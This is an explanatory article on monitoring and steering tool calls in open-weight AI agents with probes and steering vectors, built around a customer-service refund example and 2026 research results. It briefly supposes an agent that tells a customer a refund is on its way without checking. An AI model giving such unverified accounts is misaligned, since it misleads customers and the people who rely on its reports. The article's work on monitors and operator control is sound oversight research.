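# Controlling tool calls in open-weight AI agents with signals from inside the model

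## What a tool-call decision is and what open weights let an operator see

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. On each pass, the model writes text. If the text is a tool call, which is a request to use a tool such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, the software carries out the request and gives the model the result, and the model continues. The agent acts on things outside the conversation through tool calls, so a mistake in one can cost money.

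An agent's operator, the organisation that runs it, usually supervises tool calls from outside the model, by reading logs and limiting which tools the agent has. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the operator can also read and alter the numbers the model computes just before a call. Several research groups showed in 2026 that these numbers carry a good deal of information about the coming call, but it is far less clear how much control they give the operator.

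### One turn of the loop

A firm that sells kitchen appliances online might run Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own servers as a customer-service agent. The agent has four tools: search_help searches the firm's help pages, read_account fetches a customer's orders, send_email sends a message, and issue_refund pays money back. A customer writes that a blender from order 5521 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

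Before the model sees any of this, the harness (the software and standing prompt around the model) puts together a longer text, of which the customer's sentence is a small part. This text describes each tool in JSON, a structured text format. According to Qwen's developer guide, *Function Calling*, each description includes the tool's name, what it does and which parameters it accepts. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) call the role instructions, tool descriptions and format rules together the "prompt scaffold". The scaffold runs to several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). In the simulated telecom support conversations that they also studied, the context had grown to between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools on offer.

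The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Qwen3's vocabulary includes a special token that opens a tool call. With the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, the reply starts with this token if it makes a call and with an ordinary word if it answers the customer in text. This outcome is usually called a "decision", which need only mean that the computation produces one result or the other. Having the decision at a single, known token is very convenient for experimenters, but not every setup works this way. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before the call, so the opening token arrives later. Other model families use different markers, as the Spanish edition of Google's Gemma 4 guide, *Llamada a función con Gemma 4*, shows.

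After the opening token the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments:

`{"name": "read_account", "arguments": {"order": "5521"}}`

At this point no account has changed. Hugging Face, the platform where most open-weight models are published, explains in its guide *Tool use* that a model can only request a tool call, which the developer's code has to handle. The harness parses the text, runs the function and appends the result to the conversation. The model then runs a second time and might request issue_refund. On a third pass, it might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

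A tool call is executed only after the model has finished writing it, so any check must run between those two steps or earlier. Developers don't have to add a check between them. Qwen's sample code looks up whatever function the model named and runs it immediately.

The loop also explains why one bad call can do more harm than one bad sentence. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the loop. At step t, the agent has a goal g and a belief state b_t, which is its working picture of the situation. It forms a plan from these, turns the plan into an action, observes what the action changed, and updates its belief state to b_(t+1), from which the next plan starts. An error in one step therefore becomes an input to the next. If read_account fetches the wrong customer's orders, the agent may reason sensibly from them and still issue the wrong refund.

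### Four questions inside one decision

A tool-call decision involves at least four questions, and an agent can fail on each of them separately.

Here, a task needs a tool if the model would fail without one. This depends on the model as much as on the task, because a larger model may remember what a smaller one has to look up. Suppose the firm cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last month. A customer asks how long she has, but nothing in the model's internal state indicates that the question calls for a search, and the model gives the outdated answer of 30 days from memory.

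A model can call a tool it doesn't need or fail to call one it does. The first error is more common, but the second can be worse. For example, a customer may ask whether his refund has gone out, which the model can only find out by calling read_account. The model's internal state may strongly indicate that the call is needed, yet the model may still give a friendly reply that the refund is on its way, without checking.

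A tool-call decision includes which tool to call and what arguments to give it. For example, an agent might correctly choose to call read_account but put the order number in the customer number field, and so open a stranger's account.

A tool call can be correct as text and still have a bad result when it runs. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent requests issue_refund for the right order and amount. If the customer's bank has already reversed the payment, the firm pays twice.

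In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays similarly sort outcomes into correct, missed, unnecessary and high-risk calls. They grade risk by the likely consequence of an action, not its topic. Reading a record is low risk even if the record is about money, while outbound communication is high risk, so send_email would rank above read_account.

The separation matters because a detector learns to predict only what its training labels record. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore uses one detector for whether a tool is necessary and another for whether the model goes on to call one, both based on the same internal states. Even if the necessity detector performed well, the appliance firm would learn little from it about whether the agent will call a needed tool.

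### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state (or activation) at that layer. Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

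A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and convert the total to a probability. The formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w the weights, b the constant and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, a simplified hidden state with only three numbers might be h = (2, −1, 0.5). With w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the label is "this task needs a tool", the probe's estimate is 73%. For another message with h = (0, 1, 1), the total is −1 and the estimate is 27%. Training finds the w and b that fit a set of labelled examples, without changing the language model.

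The timing of the probe also matters. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) probes the model's state at the last token before the model writes anything, to predict whether a tool is necessary. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes the state at the last token of the finished call, to predict whether the call is wrong. The later probe can use information about the tool name and arguments, and it still runs before the call is executed, so the harness could hold the call back.

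To judge a probe, researchers often report its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose the appliance firm tests a probe for wrong calls on six past calls. The three wrong ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong call scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a wrong call with a sound one (0.4 is lower than 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probes for tool necessity scored 0.89 to 0.96 across six models on 2,250 tasks that they had not seen in training.

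To use the probe to stop calls, the firm has to choose a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three wrong calls and flags none of the sound ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three wrong calls but also flags the sound call that scored 0.6, for a false-alarm rate of one in three. The probe and its AUROC are the same at both thresholds. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance, since an agent that makes 20,000 sound calls a day would set off 200 false alarms. A monitor consists of a probe, a threshold and an action to take when there is an alarm.

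Steering changes a model's hidden states, whereas a probe only reads them. The most common method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect that matters. For example, "refund order 5521" leads to a call and "explain the refund for order 5521" does not. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. In one pair, the call prompt gives (3, 1) and the no-call prompt gives (1, 2), so subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1). In another pair, the states are (5, 2) and (1, 1), a difference of (4, 1). The steering vector is the average difference, (3, 0). Adding it to a new state (0, 2) gives (3, 2), which should push the model towards a call, and subtracting it should push the model away from one. Gong and colleagues built their vector this way from 300 pairs of coding prompts, each pair differing in a single verb, and applied it at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

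### What open weights add

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to the provider's machines and gets text back. A typical reply, like the sample in Qwen's documentation, contains the function's name, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and an empty field for token probabilities. Some services fill in that field, which lets a user calculate perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the output was under the model's own probabilities. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses perplexity as the baseline for its probes. The reply does not include the model's hidden states, and the user cannot change them.

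This is also true when the hosted model is open-weight, because the developer has published the weights but only whoever runs the machines can access the hidden states. An operator who runs their own server still has to add code that copies hidden states out or writes changes in, since the usual serving programs answer in the same text-only format. Open weights are also not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that comes with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The appliance firm can see what its model computes, but it cannot look up which training examples led it to do so.

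Operators have cruder controls that don't use hidden states, and an internal signal is worth adding only if it improves on what they achieve alone. *Tool Calling*, the manual for the widely used serving program vLLM, lists settings that leave the choice to the model, require at least one call, forbid all calls, or name the function to use. The firm can also leave issue_refund off the list of tools or have a person approve each refund.

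Operators can now run strong models this way. In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on an index of general ability, and placed Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, it published a comparison that included AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of professional work (Amazon, 2026). The open-weight models in it were Kimi K3.1 Pro (73.3), Ergo (70.0), GLM 5.3 (62.2) and Mistral Large 4 (57.8), and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 76.4.

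Almost none of the research on internal signals concerns models like these. Most of the experiments use models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, and Tatsat and Shater with GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times the largest models in the usual experiments. Only about 104 billion of them are active at a time, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so many firms that want this model will rent it from a host and lose access to its hidden states. Smaller models are closer in size to the ones studied and easier for a firm to run itself. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face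 in its first month, a record for the platform according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

### From a readable signal to control

The appliance firm wants controllability, the degree to which an operator can set which tool calls an agent makes and have the agent follow that setting with a known error rate. A firm that sets the rule "no refund before the agent has read the account" but doesn't know how often the agent breaks it does not have controllability in this sense.

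Research on hidden states can support four claims about a signal, each stronger than the one before: the signal is readable, it is a cause of the tool call, changing it has predictable results, and an operator can depend on it in deployment. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, but it is easy to treat it that way without noticing.

A signal is readable if a probe can predict the call from it on new cases. This alone shows little about how the model chooses a tool, because the hidden state may only reflect the user's message. If a customer's message contains the word "refund", almost any classifier can guess that `issue_refund` is coming. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests this with a separate text encoder that saw only the user's request, and the encoder identified the right tool about as well as the model's hidden state did.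 In Gemma and Llama models without instruction training, the right tool was readable from the hidden state, but the models made little use of that information and were poor at writing the call.

To show that a signal causes tool calls, one has to change it and watch what the model does. Tatsat and Shater deleted the features that their probe relied on most and ran the probe again. As they note, this tests the monitor and doesn't show what produces the model's own call. Gong and colleagues provide good evidence of a cause because they intervened on the model itself. On held-out coding prompts, adding their vector turned every text reply into a call, and subtracting it turned every call into text. When they repeated the test with web search, database queries and email, a random vector of the same size changed nothing.

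The vector switched tool calls perfectly in the coding test but was less reliable in the long telecom conversations. At the same strength, it suppressed only 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. The rates for a random vector were 1.5% and 0%, so the original vector still had a causal effect, but the coding test did not predict how large that effect would be. A firm that relied on that test and used the vector to stop refunds would have failed to block nearly two thirds of the calls.

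Dependability also requires the error rate to hold for next month's customers, after someone rewrites the prompt or adds a fifth tool, and against people trying to get a refund they are not owed. The rate must also measure an error that the firm cares about. The telecom figures measure whether the first token switched, which could mean either that a mistake was prevented or that a customer was left without help.

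An operator does not always need all four claims. A probe that only pauses suspicious calls for review can be useful even if the signal it reads plays no part in producing them. Steering needs a signal that does help produce the calls, since it works only through the model's own computation. In both cases, the operator needs the error rate measured on its own agent.

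## Whether a tool is needed, and whether the model already knows

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests whether a model needs a tool by having it try every task in the paper's benchmark, When2Tool, without tools. The paper labels a task as not needing a tool for that model if the model answers correctly, and as needing one if it fails.

The label varies with the model. Qwen3-32B solved 82.8% of When2Tool's easy test tasks without tools, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0%, so the smaller model needed a tool for most of the "easy" tasks. The label also omits whether the tool would help, whether the call is worth its cost, and whether the agent is allowed to make it, all of which matter to operators.

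### Need, usefulness and cost

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish the necessity, utility and affordability of a tool call. They run each task once without the tool and once with a required call, and score both answers from 0 to 1. A call is necessary if the score without the tool is below an acceptable level. Its utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and can be negative. Affordability concerns how many calls are allowed. If the limit is K, the best policy is to make them on the K tasks where their utility is highest.

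Suppose the appliance firm's agent scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on three customer questions without searching, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7 with a search. If the minimum acceptable score is 0.9, the first two questions need a tool. The gains from searching are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3. If the firm can pay for only one search, it should use it on the second question, even though the agent scored lower on the first. A search could not have improved the third score, which was already perfect.

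Wu and colleagues tested six open-weight models and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with a web search tool and a calculator. In one set of tasks, the model had to write a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real chat logs. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of them, and a search improved 44% of those answers. For the 150 it could already handle, a search made 32% of the answers worse. For example, it described "Sky Blue" as a colour with no factual errors when it didn't search, but after a search it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

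The calculator was an even clearer example of a tool failing to help a model that needed help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 18% of word problems with large numbers on its own, so it needed help with the other 82%. When the researchers made it use the calculator, it solved 2% of the problems.

The researchers also compared these true values with the models' judgement. They asked each model whether it needed help, without describing any tool, and separately recorded whether it called the tool when it had the choice. Neither matched the true values well, and the stated need changed with the wording of the question. On the 500 names, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and Llama-3.2-3B always did. In hindsight, the best policy would have searched for 51% of the names with Mistral and 57% with Llama. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. With a perfect choice of searches,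 it would have scored 0.94. Stating a price and a total budget in the prompt, but not the number of calls remaining, did not keep the models' spending under control.

### What happens when a prompt discourages calls

When2Tool has 18 environments, each a small simulated setting with its own tools. Fifteen pose single-step tasks and three chain three dependent steps. They cover three kinds of need:

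- **Computation.** The numbers may be too large, as the tasks range from 20 + 20 to products of twelve-digit numbers.
- **Knowledge.** The model may not have the fact. An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks for the coolant class of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", which the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training.
- **Execution.** The model knows the rules but may slip while applying them, for example when it traces a program through 20 iterations.

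Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks, for a total of 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. The six models were four sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama. Without tools they solved on average 69.4% of the easy test tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

With tools available and no special instruction, the models called them far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy single-step tasks. Telling Qwen3-14B that tools are expensive and should be used sparingly reduced its calls, but also lowered its accuracy by 8.8 percentage points on easy tasks and 27.3 points on hard ones. For every 100 calls avoided, it lost about 15 correct answers on easy tasks and 58 on hard ones.

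This is roughly what one would expect from a prompt that makes the model less inclined to call tools in general, since it doesn't specify which calls are needed. Most calls on hard tasks are needed, so cutting one there usually means losing a correct answer. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, as the same prompt slightly raised its accuracy on easy and medium tasks and barely changed it on hard ones.

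The researchers also had the models write out whether they needed a tool before acting. For Qwen3-14B, combining this with the "sparingly" prompt reduced the number of correct answers lost per 100 saved calls to about 7 on easy tasks and 35 on hard ones. Reasoning helped, but it still led the model to skip calls it needed. This method relies on the model's stated judgement of its own ability, and Wu and colleagues found such judgements to be poor.

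When the Llama models reasoned first, their accuracy fell sharply even with the ordinary prompt, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, and tool calls nearly or entirely stopped. The models wrote that they were going to call a tool but never produced a valid call. Because they failed at writing the call correctly, the drop is little evidence of how well they judge whether a tool is needed.

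### Probe and Prefill

The When2Tool probe takes as input the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers, joined end to end, which is 209,920 numbers for Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained it on 900 single-step tasks, with a penalty on large weights because there are far more numbers than examples. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 on new tasks, but 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks alone, where the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. When trained on only 90 tasks, the probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.81 on every model.

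Probe and Prefill uses this score to influence the reply:

1. The model processes the prompt, as it has to anyway, and the software copies the hidden states at the last token.
2. The probe converts them to a probability that the task needs a tool, and the software compares this with a threshold.
3. The software writes the first sentence of the model's reply. Below the threshold, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there, and it can still do the opposite.

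This adds less than a millisecond and, unlike steering, does not edit the hidden states. Unlike prompts, the threshold gives the operator an adjustable control over how often the model calls tools. On Qwen3-4B, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the calls on 2,250 tasks from 2,216 to 657, while accuracy fell from 91.1% to 74.7%.

At a threshold of 0.5, the method made 38% fewer calls on average across the six models and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The project page of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* still gives an older figure of 48%, which seems to come from misreading the average saving of 0.48 calls per task as a percentage. The table shows how many correct answers each method lost per 100 calls saved, compared with the ordinary prompt.

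| Method (average of six models) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use sparingly" prompt | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| "Use sparingly" prompt with reasoning first | 8.8 | 19.1 | 34.7 |
| Probe and Prefill, threshold 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Qwen3-32B lost 4.0, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. Excluding Llama-3.3-70B, the other five models lost an average of 3.1 points. The Llama models also tended not to follow the prefilled sentence. The researchers tried a stricter version that forces either a tool call or a final answer by starting the reply with the opening of one or the other. This restored control over the number of calls, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was only 56.0% at the same threshold.

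The method can also add calls when a model makes too few. By default, Llama-3.3-70B called tools too rarely on the three-step tasks. With the probe, its calls rose from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%.

On Qwen3-4B, the researchers also tested choosing the first sentence with signals other than the probe, which reads hidden states. The best alternative at a similar number of calls was to ask the model whether it could solve the task without tools and use the probability it gave to "No". At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, against 90.4% for the probe. The probe's three-point advantage is real, but the alternative needs only token probabilities, which some hosted services provide.

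### Does the model "already know"?

The paper's title claims that agents already know when to call tools. A probe that predicts failure might use information in the hidden state about the model's own abilities, such as whether it remembers a fact. Or it might use information about the task (long numbers, an odd name, a nested loop), from which an outsider could also guess that the model will fail. Only the first deserves to be called self-knowledge, and a probe could reach a high AUROC with either.

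The scores within each difficulty level rule out the simplest version of the second explanation. A probe that only sorted easy tasks from hard ones would score at chance within a level, but the lowest score for any model at any level was 0.83. The probe could still have learned, for example, that models fail at custom hash functions and succeed at simple text patterns, because each level mixes fifteen kinds of task and all fifteen appear in the training data.

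The researchers tested this further by training a second probe on Qwen3-4B to tell easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of which tasks the model had got right. At a threshold of 0.7, this probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the original gave 84.8% with 0.456. Training on measured need therefore seemed to help, but the gap is small, and the second probe had only 600 training tasks. The researchers concede that the original probe may still depend on surface cues to difficulty.

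The researchers also tested the probe on unfamiliar tasks. When they trained it on three of the five environments in a category and tested it on all five, the trade-off between accuracy and number of tool calls hardly changed, but the probe had already seen three of those five in training. They also applied the Qwen3-4B probe, without retraining, to six public sets of factual questions that the model could answer with a search tool. Its AUROC dropped from 0.95 to between 0.68 and 0.80. Some of what the probe learned from arithmetic and invented facts does carry over to real questions, though much of its original score seems specific to the benchmark. Probes trained on the new questions did only somewhat better, at 0.64 to 0.84. At their best settings, these retrained probes cut searches by 56% on one set and by 6% on another.

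Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a tool is needed on more natural questions, and got similarly modest results. Across six models and three sets of search tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.88. On questions based on real users' requests, no model exceeded 0.67. Their labels are noisier than When2Tool's, because another language model judged most of the answers, and natural questions don't fall into such clear levels of difficulty. Their probes also read only the final layer, but this probably isn't the main reason for the lower scores, because final-layer probes on When2Tool still scored 0.86 to 0.93.

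Their 500 names and terms may be the best evidence for self-knowledge. Every prompt is the same sentence with a different name in it, so the probe can learn almost nothing from length or format. It scored about 0.80 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, but only 0.55 for Mistral Small 3.1. The researchers also trained a smaller, separate text model on the same labels, but it saw only the question. GPT-OSS-120B's answers scored 0.71 when the text model chose 348 searches and 0.78 when the hidden-state probe chose 351. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 with no searches and 0.76 with a search every time, so 348 searches chosen at random would also have given about 0.71. The text model had learned nothing useful, and a better one might close part of the gap with the probe.

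So the hidden states of some models probably contain a moderate amount of information about what the model can answer, and the scores near 0.96 mix this with the visible difficulty of the task. A cleaner test would take two models that fail on different tasks and check whether each model's probe predicts its own model's failures better than the other model's. The mixture may not matter to an operator whose questions stay the same. It matters more when the facts change, as when the appliance firm shortened its return period. The question still looks easy and the model still has the old answer stored, so neither kind of information would show that the answer is out of date.

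### Asking, abstaining and handing over

A need probe can only lead to a tool call or a direct answer, and sometimes both are bad. Mistral Small 3.1 was much worse at word problems when it had to use the calculator. When Wu and colleagues used their need probe to determine when the model called the tool, accuracy on those problems fell from 51% to 43%. They also trained probes to predict utility directly, but these were less reliable because they had to predict both the tool's output and whether the model would use it well.

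An agent that cannot answer alone can also ask the user for missing information, abstain, or pass the task to a stronger model. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small trained networks, called heads, to a model whose weights stay fixed. One head estimates whether the model's answer is adequate, and the software passes the task to a larger model if the estimate is below 0.8. The other head scores three options: asking for information, calling a tool and abstaining. If none scores above 0.5, the model's direct answer stands.

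Both heads read the hidden states of the tokens the model has generated, not the prompt's. They normally run after the model has finished a draft, so they use more information than the When2Tool probe but save less computation. A version of the first head that reads only the first 200 tokens performs worse, with an AUROC of about 0.8.

The second head made the choice among options more accurate, but still far from reliable. On When2Call, a benchmark in which the model must answer, call a tool, ask or abstain, it raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model from 52.7% to 65.1%. For trivia questions, the researchers used the first head to trigger a web search in place of a larger model. This increased the number of searches by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67 to 518 and reduced the number of needed searches it missed from 708 to 244.

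Telling a model to hand over when unsure hardly worked. Qwen3.5-9B handed over only 4 of 1,581 tasks that involved finding items on a screen, although it got more than half of all the tasks wrong. When the head decided instead, accuracy rose from 47% to 64%, close to the larger model's 65%, and using the larger model cost 40% less than if it had done every task.

Probes can also predict what kind of capability a request needs before any particular tool is considered. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three yes-or-no questions about a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world or only observes it. On 920 test requests, the probes for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Classifiers that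 used only the text scored 83% to 86%, so most of this information is in the wording.

The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number asked for. The probes' joint accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The probes were most reliable on the question about changing the world. The Llama 3.1 8B probe answered it correctly for 97% of the requests designed to mislead about it.

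When the researchers asked the models to classify the same 920 requests in words, joint accuracy was much lower, at 54% to 69%. For Llama, nearly all of the gap came from two of the three questions. On the third, whether a request changes the world, its written answers were 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for the probe. A firm that only wants to know whether a customer is asking for an action could ask the model and skip the probe.

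### A refund that should be refused

Suppose a customer bought a blender 40 days ago, the return period is 14 days, and she writes, "Please refund my blender." The model can't refund her without calling `issue_refund`, so the request needs the tool by When2Tool's procedure. The call is also useful by Wu and colleagues' definition, because the request succeeds only with it and it takes almost no resources to run. A probe like that of Choo and colleagues would correctly classify the request as one that changes the world. These signals are all accurate, but the agent should still refuse because the return period has passed.

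Success could instead mean handling the request according to the firm's policy, in which case a polite refusal succeeds and the refund tool is unnecessary. That definition is reasonable, but it puts a judgement about permission into the necessity label, and somebody has to make that judgement for every training example. When2Tool has no examples that require this judgement, because its tasks have exact answers and a model never does better by declining.

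Relabelling would also not fix a more basic problem. A second customer might send the same message but have bought her blender five days ago. If the rest of the prompt is also the same, the model computes the same hidden states for both customers, so any probe must give them the same score. The purchase date enters the conversation only after `read_account` returns it. Other grounds for refusal, such as a fraud warning in a separate system, may never enter it.

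Probe and Prefill could even make matters worse here. When the score is high, it would start the reply with a sentence about needing a tool. This is fine if the model then calls `read_account`, but the sentence doesn't name a tool, so the model might go straight to `issue_refund`. The option to abstain in *Multi-Head Latent Control* doesn't fit either, because it covers requests that the agent can't fulfil with its tools, and here `issue_refund` is available and would work.

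The firm therefore has to check permission separately. The harness can compare the purchase date with the return period before it executes any refund, regardless of the model's hidden states. The tool-need probe that Tatsat and Shater built at Barclays would not replace this check, but such a probe could help earlier, by catching replies that promise or deny a refund before the agent has looked at the account.

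## What starts a tool call inside the model, and how far it can be turned up or down

A model does not always call a tool when it needs one. To find out what triggers a call, Gong and colleagues looked for the smallest prompt change that makes a model reply in text instead of calling a tool.

### A one-word switch

The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a single tool, write_file, and a programming task that began by asking it to "write" a function. The model started its reply with a tool call. When they changed only "write" to "discuss", it replied in text. The full set had five action verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). The researchers kept only pairs of prompts in which changing the verb switched the reply from a tool call to text, so the contrast is sharper than in ordinary requests. Of the 500 pairs, they used 300 for the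 analysis and held out 200 for testing.

How often a verb leads to a tool call depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a call in 4% of requests when the tool was write_file and in all of them when it was submit_review. "Write" led to a call in 100% of requests with write_file and 34% with submit_review. The rate seems to depend on whether the tool can do what the verb asks for.

The researchers used activation patching to locate the difference inside the model. They ran the "write" prompt and stored its hidden states. Then they ran the "discuss" prompt, replaced the hidden state at one layer and one token with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the reply opened with a tool call, the stored state carried enough of the difference to change the outcome. The swap worked at the verb in earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At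 layer 24 of 36, swapping the last token's state produced a call on every held-out analysis prompt.

A linear probe on the last token distinguished the two kinds of request much earlier, with an AUROC above 0.9 at layer 1. But they hardly differ along the direction that controls the call in the first fifteen layers, and the difference grows sharply only in layers 20 to 23. The early probe detects what the user asked for, long before the model computes the state that controls its reply.

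### Measuring the tool-call vector

The tool-call vector v is the average layer-24 state of the action prompts in the training pairs minus that of the analysis prompts. To measure its effect, Gong and colleagues used the logit of the token that opens a call, which is the raw score the model gives that token before it turns scores into probabilities. With z for the average logit over a group of prompts, they defined:

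sufficiency = [z(analysis + v) − z(analysis)] / [z(action) − z(analysis)]

necessity = [z(action) − z(action − v)] / [z(action) − z(analysis)]

The action prompts had an average logit of 32.28 and the analysis prompts 25.11, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to the analysis prompts raised their average logit to 32.50, so sufficiency is 7.39/7.17, or 1.03. Subtracting it from the action prompts lowered theirs to 24.80, so necessity is 7.48/7.17, or 1.04. A value of 1 means the vector moves the logit as far as changing the verb does.

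The formula shows that subtracting the vector cancels the effect of the verb, but "necessity" is a strong word for this because other prompts might lead to a call in another way. The vector also doesn't correspond to one small part of the model. Copying the outputs of 18 selected components from action runs into analysis runs recovered the whole difference in score, but copying the outputs of 18 components picked at random recovered 98% of it.

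The choice of layer also matters. In a separate test, the model still made calls on 45.7% of action prompts after the researchers subtracted a vector built at layer 22, but made none after they subtracted one built at layer 24. Adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of the analysis prompts in that test, so a small part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

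### The prompt creates a tendency to call

Next, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt scaffold to see which ones make the model tend to call tools. They compared analysis requests with neutral ones, which used verbs such as "handle" and "consider", and measured the average probability that the reply would open with a tool call.

| Scaffold given to Qwen3-8B | Neutral request | Analysis request |
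|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format rules | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
| Without the tool description | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
| Without the format rules | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format rules only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |

The format rules explain how to write a tool call. When the prompt contained these rules but no tool description, the model opened a call almost every time, even when asked to discuss something. With the description added, whether the model opened a call depended on the request. Some of this change was due to the extra length, because neutral text as long as the description also lowered the figure for opening a call on analysis requests, to 0.1553.

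The tendency depends on whether there is a task. With the full scaffold in place, the model made no calls in response to greetings, empty messages or unrelated questions, but it made a call 32.3% of the time when given a task with no request verb.

So the prompt has already made a call likely, and "write" mostly leaves it in place while "discuss" suppresses it. To test this, the researchers split the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 small features. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap between the two kinds of prompt as features that were more active on action prompts. One of the analysis features is associated with words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". When the researchers switched off the five strongest suppressing features, calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they switched off random suppressing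 features from the same layers instead, the rate was 2.5%.

This is good evidence that the five features suppress tool calls. They are evidently only part of the mechanism, since about three quarters of the analysis prompts still got a text reply. Suppression outweighed promotion by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3 in all seven models examined.

The later layers turn the state into a token. Three attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) draw more on the format rules when the user asks for action. When the researchers added the vector to an analysis prompt, these heads supported the call token about as strongly as they do on an action prompt.

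If the appliance firm's agent works the same way, a developer who tidies the format rules could change how often the agent calls tools, even if the instructions about refunds stay the same.

### Where the control weakens

Gong and colleagues built a separate vector for each of the seven models and tested it in three less controlled settings. The first used new tools for web search, databases and email. The second used requests that only imply an action, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". The third was τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, which includes the telecom conversations in which the Qwen3-8B vector stopped only 36.7% of calls. The table gives the percentage of replies that switched. The figures for new tools are averages of the rates for stopping and inducing calls.

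| Model | New tools | Implied requests: calls stopped | τ²-Bench: calls stopped | τ²-Bench: calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 93.1 | 36.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 7.5 |
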